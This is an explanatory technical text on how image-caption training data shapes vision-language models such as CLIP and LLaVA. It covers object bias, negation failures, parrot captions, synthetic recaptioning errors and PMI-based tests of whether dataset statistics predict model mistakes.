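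For each object, $s^{+}$ is the average embedding similarity between pairs of images that both show it, and $s^{-}$ is the average for pairs in which only one image shows it. The second term does the same for attributes. A positive result means that sharing an object increases the similarity of two images' embeddings more than sharing an attribute does.

In the **modality gap**, image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space they are supposed to share, so even a perfect caption lies some distance from its image. The simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Schrodi and colleagues also use a relative measure, which compares the distance between matching image-text pairs with the distances among images and among texts.

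To test the cause, they built a dataset in which they controlled both the images and the captions. Each image shows a handwritten digit, which counts as the object, with five attributes that vary: thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption names the digit and all five attributes, for example "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue", while a sparse one might be "1-blue". The researchers trained small CLIP models on the same images but varied how many attributes the captions named. As the captions named more attributes, the object bias and the modality gap shrank, and accuracy improved.

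They then checked the modality gap on real data by training three CLIP models on the web dataset CC12M, using full, half or quarter captions. The gap was smaller with fuller captions.

Schrodi and colleagues also used the digits to show that a model's bias depends on which factor captions always name, not simply on which words are most common. In LAION-2B, attribute words are more common than object words. In one version of the digit dataset, every word occurred equally often, but every caption named the digit while only some named a given attribute. The models still showed a bias towards digits of 0.34 to 0.41, depending on embedding size. When every caption named every attribute, a smaller bias towards digits remained, between 0.14 and 0.22, even though attribute words now outnumbered digit words. When captions always named another factor instead, such as colour, the models became biased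 towards that factor.

For object bias, at least, the relevant figure is how often captions mention an object when it is in the picture. A keyword rate for the whole dataset doesn't measure this. "Keyboard" could be a common word in LAION because of shops that sell keyboards, even if captions of desks almost never mention the keyboard on the desk.

An investigator should still be careful about using either effect to explain a failure. Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and performance on attributes among 98 contrastive models, so object bias may not be why a model gets colours wrong. Models with a larger modality gap even did slightly better on standard tests, apparently because of other differences such as model size.

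The idea that captions limit what an image encoder learns is older than this work. *CLIP-Lite* (2021) warned that its encoder learned only the concepts that annotators mentioned, and was poor at counting. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, measured the effect by comparing CLIP-style training with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses images alone. They matched the two methods closely and tested how well the resulting image features worked on other recognition tasks.

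When trained on 100,000 Flickr photographs, the caption-trained model, which also used the titles their owners had given them, averaged 34.7%, while the image-only model averaged 55.5%. Flickr users seldom restate what anyone can see in the picture, as Grice would expect. Replacing the titles with a captioning model's descriptions raised the caption-trained model's average to 54.8%. On COCO, whose annotators had to describe the important parts of each image, training with human captions gave 57.5% and image-only training gave 56.0%. Captions assembled from COCO's object labels, which named every labelled object and always used the same term for it, gave 59.2%. These tests measure object recognition, so they show the effect of leaving out objects but not of leaving out counts or negations.

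### Missing words or an easy objective

CLIP may fail on "not" because learning the word would hardly have helped it match its training captions to images, rather than because of a defect in its design. An investigator who examined only the model's components might correctly find that adding "not" to a caption barely moves the embedding, but mistakenly conclude that this kind of text encoder can't represent negation.

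Other researchers blame the contrastive objective, which they consider too easy. In a batch of captions about laptops, coffee and dogs, a model can find the right match from the nouns alone and ignore "not". To fix this, they usually add hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single detail, such as "a laptop with a keyboard" for a photograph of a laptop without one.

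There is good evidence that a model can stop learning from the objective before it can tell similar captions apart. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) describes fine-tuning Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, in batches of 128. Within a few dozen steps, long before the model could separate similar captions, the loss fell below 0.00001, which is small enough that almost no further learning happens. The loss wouldn't fall so quickly in ordinary CLIP training, though, because Long-CLIP starts out well trained and OpenAI used much larger batches of 32,768.

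Adding the missing information to captions has also had mixed results. According to *SuperCLIP* (2025), contrastive models got worse when machine-written descriptions replaced all of the original captions. Santurkar and colleagues saw a large improvement from the same kind of replacement, but they started from Flickr titles, which left more room for improvement. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) notes that models trained on captions with negation still have trouble with it, and concludes that the problem lies in how models compare images with texts, not just in a shortage of data.

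*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), by contrast, reports better matching of attributes to objects without any hard negatives, and adds that hard negatives often harm performance on natural data. So hard negatives aren't the only remedy for this related weakness, but the result doesn't settle whether the same is true for negation.

Pokhrel and colleagues narrow down where the failure lies. They left CLIP's encoders unchanged and altered only how they score a caption. For "a kitchen with no toaster", a small text model finds and removes the negated part. CLIP scores the image against "a kitchen", then separately against "a photo of a toaster", and a high toaster score lowers the total. If the caption is just "no toaster", the simplest version of the method gives it the score

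$$\text{score}=2c-e$$

where $e$ is the evidence for a toaster and $c$ is a reference level that separates weak evidence from strong. The more the image looks as if it contains a toaster, the lower the score. With a version of this rule that also compares the answer options with each other, a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B went from 24.8% to 82.4% on the COCO questions.

The image encoder had therefore recorded which objects were present. The model lacked a correct use of "no", which Pokhrel and colleagues supplied in the formula. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) similarly claims that each encoder keeps information about word order and attributes, but that the model loses it when comparing image with text. Neither result shows whether the training data or the training objective is responsible, because either could have left the two encoders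 badly matched.

The two accounts are also less opposed than they look. Kamath and colleagues observe in an appendix that when a caption contains one of their keywords, the keyword usually comes after the most important content, so the model can match the caption to the image without it. A batch of 32,768 pairs from LAION-2B would contain about 33 captions with a true "not", enough for the word to appear in every training step. But the word would affect the loss much only if the batch also contained a caption that matched the image about as well except for the negation. Because negations are so scarce in the data, that will rarely happen, which makes the objective easier.

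Separating the two causes would take three models trained on the same images:

1. One with the original captions.
2. One with negations added to many captions, in randomly assembled batches.
3. One with exactly the captions of the second model, but with contradictory captions placed in the same batch.

If the second model handles negation well and the third does no better, the problem was a shortage of data. If only the third succeeds, the problem was the training objective. Both models need identical captions, because hard negatives for negation normally add new negated sentences, and a gain could then come from either the new sentences or the new objective. Schrodi and colleagues used the same logic to study the modality gap, which other researchers had attributed to the contrastive loss. They trained CLIP on pairs of identical images, so that neither side held extra information, and found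 a small gap of 0.058. When they cropped one image of the pair half of the time and kept the loss the same, the gap grew to 0.265.

The question is even harder for generative VLMs. They learn by predicting words, so the easy contrastive objective can affect them only through their image encoder. Their language models were also trained on a lot of text containing "not", which gave them ample opportunity to learn the word. They may lack training in checking negated statements against images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that LLaVA-1.5-7B agreed with false negative statements about images in over 40% of cases. It leaves the cause open, listing too little attention capacity and too few negated examples among the possible causes.

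On present evidence, an investigator can say that CLIP's training captions rarely contain negation and that this probably contributes to its failure to handle negation. To blame the architecture, they would have to show that a model of the same design still fails after training on plenty of negated captions.

### Auditing a set of captions

Kamath and colleagues' method works for any skill that can be detected from the words in captions. Their figures for counting in LAION-2B are the example here.

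1. **Choose the skill and define a true case.** For counting, the caption must give the number of some objects that are visible in the image.
2. **List the keywords.** Here they are "two" to "ten" and "2" to "10". It pays to read some captions first, because a word can be too ambiguous to use. Kamath and colleagues dropped "on" from their spatial list, since it mostly turned up in phrases like "on sale".
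3. **Count the captions that match.** In LAION-2B, 8.8% do.
4. **Check a random sample by hand, with the images.** The published rates imply that about 19 of the 100 sampled captions were true cases.
5. **Multiply.** The estimated true rate is 8.8% × 0.19, or 1.7%, which is a little under 40 million captions.

With 19 true cases in a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the share of true cases runs from about 12% to 28%, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.4%. That is precise enough to show that counting is much rarer in LAION than in COCO, but not to compare two datasets whose estimates are close.

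These steps correct for false matches but not for captions that express the skill in other words. To estimate how many of those the keywords miss, the auditor can draw a second sample from the captions that didn't match, which has to be large for rare skills. If 3,000 unmatched captions contain no true case, the auditor can be 95% confident that the keywords miss the skill in fewer than about 0.1% of the unmatched captions. For negation in LAION-2B, the search could still have missed as many cases as it found.

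The result is also a rate per caption, but Schrodi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the rate per relevant image matters too. Measuring that rate requires labels for the images. For the false keyboard, an auditor could check 1,000 photographs of laptops for a separate keyboard. Suppose 200 show one, and 20 of those (10%) have captions that mention it. A search of the captions would then find a separate keyboard with 2% of the laptops, although 20% of the photographs show one.

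## Checking captions for errors

A caption may mention a keyboard that isn't in the picture. There are three kinds of caption error, and a model learns something different from each. The text may be unrelated to the image, it may repeat words printed in the image, or it may be machine-written and describe things the image doesn't show.

### Text unrelated to the image

*VeCLIP* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives some typical examples from the web. One photograph shows a house with a white roof and a porch, but its alt-text is only the address. Another shows a glass of beer next to a candle, and its alt-text is "9 Misconceptions About Alcohol".

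Scattered mismatches between images and captions mostly add noise to contrastive training, because nothing in the picture predicts the text. But a model can learn an association from mismatches that repeat. If many articles about health carry stock photographs of beer, for example, the model may come to represent such photographs as similar to medical advice.

The usual test is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between an existing CLIP model's embeddings of an image and its caption. Dataset builders discard pairs that score below some threshold. An investigator can score a sample the same way and check the lowest-scoring pairs by hand.

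Mismatched images and captions can make word counts too high or too low. A search for "laptop" and "keyboard" might return an article on laptop keyboard shortcuts, illustrated with a smiling office worker. A search for "beer" would miss a picture of a glass of beer if the caption didn't mention it. Someone who trusted the laptop and keyboard count could blame a hallucination on pictures that weren't in the training data.

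### Text that repeats printed words

Product photographs, posters and book covers often have their own title printed on them, and the alt-text repeats it. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, call a caption a parrot caption if it shares at least one word with the text in its image. They ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion images from LAION-2B and computed, for each pair,

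$$\text{repeat rate}=\frac{\text{number of different caption words also printed in the image}}{\text{number of different caption words}}$$

Text appears in 54.6% of the images. A third of all images have a parrot caption, which is 61% of those that contain text. (The paper's introduction gives over 90%, which doesn't match its counts.) The average repeat rate is 15%, or 30% when near matches are included to allow for recognition errors. The published procedure doesn't exclude words like "the", so some matches are coincidences.

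Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on different selections of 3 million LAION-2B pairs and tested them on ImageNet to find out what models learn from these captions. The results below are for models of one design.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No text in the images | 22.8% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
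| Text in every image, caption made up entirely of it | 1.2% |

Printed text in an image did little harm when the caption did not mention it. When the caption consisted of the printed words, the model could match it to the image by reading, with almost no need to learn what objects look like. These captions also tend to be shorter, which may account for part of the fall in performance.

Parrot captions do help with tasks that require reading. When Lin and colleagues pre-trained BLIP only on images with text, its score on TextCaps, a captioning test that requires reading printed words, rose from 53.7 to 92.1, but its score on ordinary COCO captions fell from 115.6 to 108.9.

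Investigators can mistake a feature that responds to printed text for one that detects an object. For example, an investigator might name an internal feature "keyboard" because it is active on shop photographs of keyboards. If the word "keyboard" is printed on the boxes, the feature may be responding to the word. Three images would help to distinguish these cases: a keyboard with no brand name or label in view, the word "keyboard" on a blank background, and the original photograph with the label painted over. A feature that detects the object should respond to the first and third, and one that detects the word should respond to the second. Some features may respond to both objects and printed text, since earlier research found neurons in CLIP that do.

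### Filtering by CLIP score

LAION's builders removed image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.28. The filter was meant to remove mismatches, but it also favoured pairs with printed text in the image. Lin and colleagues showed this preference by locating the text in each image, painting over it using the surrounding pixels, and scoring the image again with the same caption. As a control, they painted over areas of each image that matched the shapes of text in other images.

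| Images from LAION-2B | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No printed text | 0.322 |
| Printed text, untouched | 0.336 |
| Printed text painted over | 0.297 |
| Other areas painted over | 0.326 |

Removing the text lowered the score by an average of 0.038, compared with 0.010 for the control. With that average drop, a pair that scored 0.30 would fall to about 0.26 and fail the filter.

All these pairs had already passed the filter, so the test can't show how many good pairs without text the filter rejected. CC12M offers a partial comparison because its builders selected pairs by rules, not by CLIP score. Text appears in 37% of its images, and the average repeat rate is 6%. However, the rules may also have removed parrot captions for other reasons.

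A high CLIP score doesn't guarantee useful training data either. One selection contained only image-caption pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3 when the text in the image was painted over. These pairs had a very high average score of 0.376, yet a model trained on 3 million of them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. A model trained on pairs whose scores rose when the text was painted over reached 18.1%, although those pairs had a lower average score of 0.319.

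Filtering captions with a model can pass its biases to later models. OpenAI's CLIP learned to read printed words from its own undisclosed data, so it scored parrot captions highly. LAION's CLIP-based filter therefore kept more of them, which gave the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B more opportunity to learn the same bias. Developers then use those models to filter and check newer datasets.

Lin and colleagues found evidence that the second generation has a stronger habit of reading text in images. They compared images of single words on plain backgrounds with the words themselves, and the average similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. But a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered image-text pairs from the web scored 0.338, and raw similarities are only roughly comparable between models. CLIP models evidently learn to read from web data even without filtering,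 and filtering probably strengthens the habit.

### What recaptioning changes

Many developers now replace or supplement alt-text with synthetic captions, which are written by a model. In an early version of the method, Lai and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe each image in fewer than 20 words, without showing it the alt-text. Vicuna then merged the description with the alt-text. In one example, the merged caption kept a house's address from the alt-text and added its white roof, front porch and garden. With 12 million training pairs, the new captions improved CLIP's scores on matching images with captions by up to 25.2 percentage points.

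Lai and colleagues expected the merging step to reduce hallucinations as well. But Vicuna never receives the image, so it cannot directly check whether the image contains the porch that LLaVA described. LLaVA processes images with OpenAI's CLIP encoder, so weaknesses in CLIP can pass through the captions into the next CLIP model.

Better captions can also change how an image encoder works internally. In *CLIP with Quality Captions*, Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues (2024) compared encoders of the same design trained on three datasets with progressively better captions. They measured attention distance, which is how far across the image an attention head typically draws information from. With noisy alt-text, the heads in the deeper layers had similar distances, which suggests that some were redundant. With filtered alt-text plus synthetic captions, the distances were more varied and a larger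 number of heads attended to nearby regions, which helps with tasks such as outlining objects. An investigator who saw only the model trained on noisy alt-text might attribute the apparent redundancy to its architecture.

Two of the three datasets contained the same images with different captions, so the captions are a plausible cause of that difference. Adding synthetic captions raised the score on a standard test of outlining objects and regions from 52.5 to 53.9. The attention measurements are descriptive, so they don't show that the change in distances caused the gain.

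Synthetic captions name more of what is visible, but they may lose the specific names that people use. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) reports that synthetic captions contained on average 20 times as many of the concepts in its test datasets as the raw captions did. But in *LAION-BVD* (2026), 300 million synthetic captions mentioned ImageNet class names about 21 million times, while the same number of web captions mentioned them 141 million times. Many of these names are for narrow categories, such as dog breeds. The two sets of captions described different images, so the type of caption may explain only part of the gap. Still, an investigator should count the words relevant to the behaviour in question before concluding that new captions are richer.

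Repetitive wording is another problem with synthetic captions. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) found that these captions improved retrieval but lowered accuracy at classifying videos, and suggests repeated phrases as the cause. To counter repetition, Lai and colleagues switched at random between the original alt-text and the merged caption during training. Huangfu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Role-SynthCLIP*, prompted the captioning model to adopt different roles, such as an analyst of composition. A CLIP model trained on 1 million of their pairs beat one trained on the best existing synthetic dataset, which had 5 million pairs, by 2.8 percentage points on COCO retrieval.

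### Errors passed from captioner to student

A synthetic caption can sound careful and still describe something that isn't in the image. Girrbach and colleagues found hallucinations in the captions of every model they tried on LAION-400M, especially when images were crowded or of poor quality. A model trained on these captions learns the errors as if they were correct.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, tested this by changing only the captions. They fine-tuned the same BLIP captioner on the COCO training images with each of four sets of captions: COCO's own, written by people, and three enriched by models. They then had it describe new photographs. The table below shows how often the captions mention an object that isn't in the image, out of the 80 kinds that COCO labels.

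| Training captions | Training captions with an invented object | Student's captions with an invented object | Student's object mentions that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| CapsFusion | 3.5% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| FuseCap | 9.2% | 13.2% | 6.3% |
| ShareGPT4V | 20.7% | 21.5% | 6.9% |

Students trained on less accurate captions invented more objects. The third column exaggerates the difference because the ShareGPT4V student writes captions of about 154 tokens, compared with about 11 for the COCO student, and longer captions have more chances for error. Per object mentioned, the error rate roughly doubles. Hirota and colleagues conclude that students amplify their captioners' errors. But the student trained on human captions also made errors that were not in its training captions, so much of the increase may be ordinary mistakes.

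Student models also learn their captioners' habits about which objects to mention. COCO's human captions mentioned visible handbags about equally often in pictures of men and women. ShareGPT4V's captions, which GPT-4 wrote from the images, mentioned them much more often in pictures of men. Across all objects, the average gap between men and women was 24.9 percentage points in ShareGPT4V's captions and 30.5 in those written by the student trained on them. Every student trained on the same images, so counting the men and women in them would not explain the difference.

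Some mismatches appear only after captioning. *i1* (2026), a recipe for training image-generation models, points out that a caption written from a full photograph may describe something that a developer later crops out. It found that captioning the cropped images instead made no meaningful difference to results, so the problem is probably minor on average. It could still mislead someone tracing a single output back to its training data, because the caption would look correct beside the original photograph.

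In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied caption errors in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from text. They had captions for 400,000 web images and used GPT-4o to check a random sample of 1,000. The paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders in the text, so its figures call for some caution.

| Captions | Objects per caption | Share judged absent | CLIP score (× 100) | Generation accuracy after training |
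|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 2.1 | 18.8% | 31.6 | 36.5% |
| LLaVA | 6.5 | 17.0% | 33.1 | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 6.5 | 19.7% | 32.6 | 41.5% |

The error rates are close, but the synthetic captions name about three times as many objects and so contain about three times as many false ones. They also name more real objects, which may be why models trained on them followed prompts better. Share-Captioner had the highest error rate and the best result, so the error rate alone doesn't predict how useful the captions are.

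CLIP scores barely reflect invented details, so a caption that is right about the main object can score high and still contain one. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) cites a mean CLIP score of 0.31 as evidence that its captions match their images. Each of those captions starts with "a photo of a" and the name of the image's class, so the score may be weak evidence that the details the captioning model added are accurate.

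Yu and colleagues flagged errors another way, by comparing the probability that LLaVA gives each word of a caption with and without the image. If "keyboard" is already very likely to follow "a laptop on a desk with a" without the image, the captioner may have based it on the preceding words rather than on the picture. Hallucinated words tended to score differently from other words, but the two groups overlapped heavily, so the test can catch only some errors. Giving suspect words less weight in training raised generation accuracy from 41.5% to 43.0% with Share-Captioner's text and from 38.8% to 40.3% with LLaVA's. With LLaVA's text, though, accuracy on the number of objects fell from 21% to 12%.

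*Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) describes an alternative method, which corrects the objects named in the captions of synthetic image-text pairs before training. In the paper's examples, this method produces more faithful captions than two earlier methods, but the methods also differ in ways other than the repair.

### Wrong answers in instruction data

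When an answer in the instruction data mentions a keyboard that isn't in the photograph, training can link the word only to what is present, such as the desk, the laptop or the earlier words of the answer. If the same mistake recurs in many answers, the model can learn to mention a keyboard whenever the image shows a desk. A later section tests whether co-occurrence in the data predicts such errors.

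*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) compares the objects that two VLMs hallucinated in the same 2,000 COCO photographs. MiniGPT-4 most often hallucinated clouds and sky, while mPlug-Owl most often hallucinated people and cars. The models had only one object in common among their ten most frequent hallucinations, and nine among their top twenty. Their different instruction data could explain this, but they also differed in image encoder, language model and pre-training data, so the comparison doesn't show why their hallucinations differed.

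An experiment can isolate the effect of instruction data only if it keeps the rest of the model the same. Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, using the LLaVA-1.5 design and 100,000 instruction examples. They used GPT-4o to replace correct answers with wrong ones, for example by changing three giraffes to two or calling them horses. With 60% of the answers wrong, the average score on 11 benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 39.1. Training on only the 40,000 correct examples gave 59.3, so most of the drop came from the wrong answers rather than from having fewer correct ones.

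The damage was mostly reversible. Gou and colleagues identified weights that mattered for wrong answers but not for correct ones. Disabling 1.4% of the model's weights in this way brought the score back to 57.1. Further training on 20,000 correct examples also helped. When they corrupted every kind of task except short question answering, the model still did well on short questions. They infer that the model had learned to give wrong answers in certain kinds of task but could still give correct ones.

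An investigator should therefore be slow to conclude from a false answer that a model can't recognize what is in the image. But GPT-4o's errors in this experiment were deliberate and varied. The experiment didn't test consistent errors, such as a captioner repeatedly adding keyboards to desks, and these may be harder to undo.

Even accurate captions might teach a model to hallucinate. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) proposes that when a caption includes details too fine for the model to perceive, training forces the model to guess them. If annotators mentioned a tiny keyboard in the background of many office photographs, the model might learn to mention keyboards in offices without seeing any. This is a hypothesis, but it means that finding no false captions doesn't rule out the training data as the cause of a hallucination.

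### Checking a caption word by word

One score for a whole caption doesn't show which word is wrong. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, obtain a score for each word from CLIP itself. One of their examples is a photograph with the caption "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope", in which "snowboard" is wrong. The check works as follows:

1. CLIP computes the similarity $s$ between the image and the caption.
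2. For each token $j$ of the caption, the method looks at how much attention the caption's end token pays to it. The end token matters because CLIP takes the caption's embedding from it.
3. The method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of $s$ with respect to that weight, then averages over the $H$ attention heads in each of the last three layers of the text encoder:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{3H}\sum_{l}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,h)}_{\text{end},j}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{\text{end},j}}$$

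4. It averages $a_j$ over the tokens of each word and flags the word if the result is below −0.00005.

A negative value means that more attention to the word would make the caption match the image less well. Here, only "snowboard" falls below the threshold.

The method is good at finding artificial errors. When researchers swapped one object in a human-written caption for a similar one, the best version picked out the wrong word 83.6% of the time. In VLM-written captions whose errors people had marked, it found a wrong phrase only 34.8% of the time. An investigator auditing synthetic captions should expect a success rate closer to 34.8%.

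It mostly misses the kinds of errors that CLIP handles badly. In a test on generated images and their prompts, it caught 34% of the wrong nouns but only 13% of the wrong prepositions and 8% of the wrong numbers. Nam and colleagues also found that it does poorly on small objects and backgrounds. These weaknesses resemble the gaps in CLIP's training captions, which rarely mention counts or positions. The best version also uses an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, so a false caption that mentions a snowboard might look correct just because the word "snowboard" appears on a banner beside the slope.

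This check would probably do badly on the caption "a keyboard beside the laptop". The laptop's built-in keys could lead CLIP to accept "keyboard", which leaves the error in the preposition "beside". If the check found no errors, that would be weak evidence that the caption is right.

Another VLM may not provide an independent check. Gou and colleagues asked their corrupted models whether each training answer was correct. By selecting the answers that the models were most confident were correct, they could identify a quarter of the correct answers with over 90% precision, even when half the answers in the data were wrong. This helps find clean examples, but these models also use CLIP's encoder, so they may accept the same false details.

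Human annotation also helps to find errors in captions. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) trained a video model to mark the false parts of captions. The model scored 55.6% on a measure that favours precision when trained on 500 human-annotated examples, and 42.5% when trained on 500 synthetic ones. An investigator could check the keyboard captions by running an object detector trained on human-drawn boxes over the images whose captions mention a keyboard, then inspecting by hand the images where the detector and the caption disagree. The detector will make the same mistake as CLIP unless its annotators labelled separate keyboards and built-in keys differently.

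## Testing whether dataset statistics predict behaviour

The co-occurrence guess about the false keyboard predicts more than one mistake. If a model invents keyboards because its training data pair them with laptops, it should also invent other objects that the data often pair with something in the picture. It should rarely invent objects that the data keep apart. Researchers test predictions of this kind in four steps:

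1. **Compute a statistic of the training data** for many cases, such as how often captions mention each pair of objects together.
2. **Measure the behaviour** for the same cases, such as how often the model reports the second object when only the first is there.
3. **Relate the two**, usually with a correlation.
4. **Look for confounders**, which are other differences between the cases that could produce the same pattern.

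### How often a concept occurs

The simplest statistic is the number of training examples that contain a concept. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) related this number to the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly class names and nouns, from 27 test datasets. An example counted towards a concept only if the caption contained the word and an automatic tagger also found the concept in the image. Both checks matter because captions in web data often don't match their images.

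CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose with the logarithm of its count $f$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in a concept's training examples adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. As an invented example, if 1,000 examples give 40% accuracy and 10,000 give 50%, reaching 60% takes 100,000. The pattern held for CLIP models trained on four datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs.

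A common concept probably has more training images that closely resemble the test images, and that resemblance could raise accuracy by itself. Udandarao and colleagues checked this by removing the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a 200-million-pair subset of LAION. Models trained on the remainder did much worse overall, but they were still more accurate on more common concepts.

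Another possible confounder is difficulty. The test sets include bird species and aircraft variants, which are hard to tell apart however many examples a model gets, and their names are probably rare in captions. Removing look-alike images doesn't rule this out.

Frequency is a poor explanation for the false keyboard. "Laptop" and "keyboard" are both common words, so the trend predicts that CLIP recognises both objects well. The guess is about how often the two occur together, which the frequency of each word doesn't measure.

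### Pointwise mutual information

A raw count of captions that mention two words together is hard to interpret, because common words often meet by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of captions that contain word $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. PMI is zero when the two words appear together as often as they would by chance, positive when they appear together more often, and negative when less often.

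All the counts in the table below are invented. They describe a dataset of 1 million captions, 10,000 of which contain "laptop".

| Second word | Captions with it | Captions with it and "laptop" | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard | 5,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 3.0 |
| case | 40,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1.1 |
| beach | 20,000 | 20 | 200 | −2.3 |

For "keyboard", the count expected by chance is 10,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 50. The actual count is 20 times that, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0.

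The second row shows a limit of PMI. "Case" has a lower PMI with "laptop" than "keyboard" does, yet 12% of the laptop captions mention a case and only 10% mention a keyboard. A model that predicts the object most likely to appear with a laptop should therefore predict a case. PMI measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance, which may not be the best predictor of what a model will hallucinate. An investigator testing whether co-occurrence predicts hallucinations should compute both PMI and the percentage of laptop captions that mention each object.

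### Recognition in unusual company

Qu and Xie used PMI to test whether CLIP recognises an object less well when the object appears in an unusual combination. They computed PMI for all pairs of the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. They selected 200,000 pairs in which one word names an ImageNet class and the other names something a picture can show. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption containing both words, and an image generator, Flux, produced the picture. They then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet class.

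In one of Qu and Xie's published examples, CLIP recognised a music speaker with a cable wrapped around its base but mistook a speaker with melted butter dripping down it for a joystick. The PMI is −19.1 for "speaker" and "cable" and −23.8 for "speaker" and "butter". The difference of 4.7 means that, relative to chance, "speaker" appears with "butter" in captions roughly a hundred times less often than with "cable". The values are negative because Qu and Xie divide their counts by the number of distinct words instead of the number of captions, which shifts every pair by the same amount and so doesn't change the correlations.

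Across the whole set, the correlation between PMI and accuracy was r = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. When Qu and Xie averaged PMI over all the word pairs in each caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap was 18 points. Larger models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 for the largest.

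### What a correlation of 0.97 describes

CLIP's accuracy on a single image is either 0 or 1, and a statistic that produces a gap of only 14 points cannot correlate at 0.97 with such scores. Qu and Xie must have grouped images with similar PMI and correlated PMI with each group's average accuracy, although they don't state how they formed the groups. Udandarao and colleagues also average within groups of concepts that have similar counts.

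Grouping images is a legitimate way to find a trend because it averages out the other factors that make some images easier to recognise, but it also hides how much those factors matter. Qu and Xie describe the 14-point difference in accuracy as a relative difference of 30%, which implies accuracy of about 47% for the highest-PMI images and 33% for the lowest. If accuracy rises steadily between those figures and the images are spread evenly over the PMI range, the correlation between PMI and correct recognition across single images is only about 0.09. PMI would then account for less than 1% of the variation in whether CLIP recognises a given image.

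By the same figures, PMI explains little about any single mistake. CLIP fails on about 67 in 100 of the lowest-PMI images, but also on about 53 in 100 of the highest-PMI images, where an unusual pairing of objects can't be the reason. So if CLIP calls the buttered speaker a joystick, the chance that this is one of the extra failures associated with low PMI is roughly one in five (14 of 67). That estimate may be too high, because it assumes the whole gap is an effect of PMI.

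Some of the gap may come from the generated pictures, because an image generator also learns from web data and may draw a speaker worse when it has to add butter. Qu and Xie acknowledge this possibility. Their second experiment largely avoids the problem by using real ImageNet photographs for the main object. They pasted a small generated picture of another object, at most 10% of the photograph's size, into each photograph at a random position. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75, and the gap was 10 points.

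That experiment changes the test image but not the model or its training data. It is good evidence that the pasted object affects CLIP's answer, but weaker evidence that co-occurrence in the captions is the cause, since objects with low PMI could also be more distracting for other reasons, such as bright colours or an unusual shape.

Qu and Xie then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs with objects pasted in. On new pasted images, the gap fell from 10 points to 1. On the generated images, however, the correlation was about as strong as after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. The model may have just learned to ignore small pasted pictures, which would help only on a test made of them. *Worse Together*, another version of the study, calls fine-tuning on a broad range of PMI values a promising strategy, but the failure on the generated images is a reason for caution. It is also a reason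 to be wary of the common argument that a suspected cause is confirmed when a fix aimed at it improves a benchmark.

### From CLIP to LLaVA

If CLIP's weakness with unusual pairs carries over to models built on it, PMI in CLIP's training captions should also predict the mistakes of LLaVA-1.5. Qu and Xie tested this on the version of LLaVA-1.5 they had rebuilt around a LAION-trained encoder. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all pairs of words from the question and its correct answer. For "who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman", the words are "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

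| Test | Correlation | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (questions that involve reading text in images) | 0.70 | 15 points |
| VQAv2, open-ended questions | 0.62 | 15 points |
| VQAv2, yes/no questions | 0.80 | 4 points |

Qu and Xie conclude that biases in the image encoder still affect the full model. But including the correct answer in the PMI calculation creates a confounder, because when an answer often appears with the words in the question, a model may be able to guess it without the image. For example, "What is on the desk beside the laptop?" with the answer "mouse" would have a high PMI, and a language model might well get it right without an image. Running the same questions without the images would test this directly. If the correlation remained, it would come at least partly from the language model.

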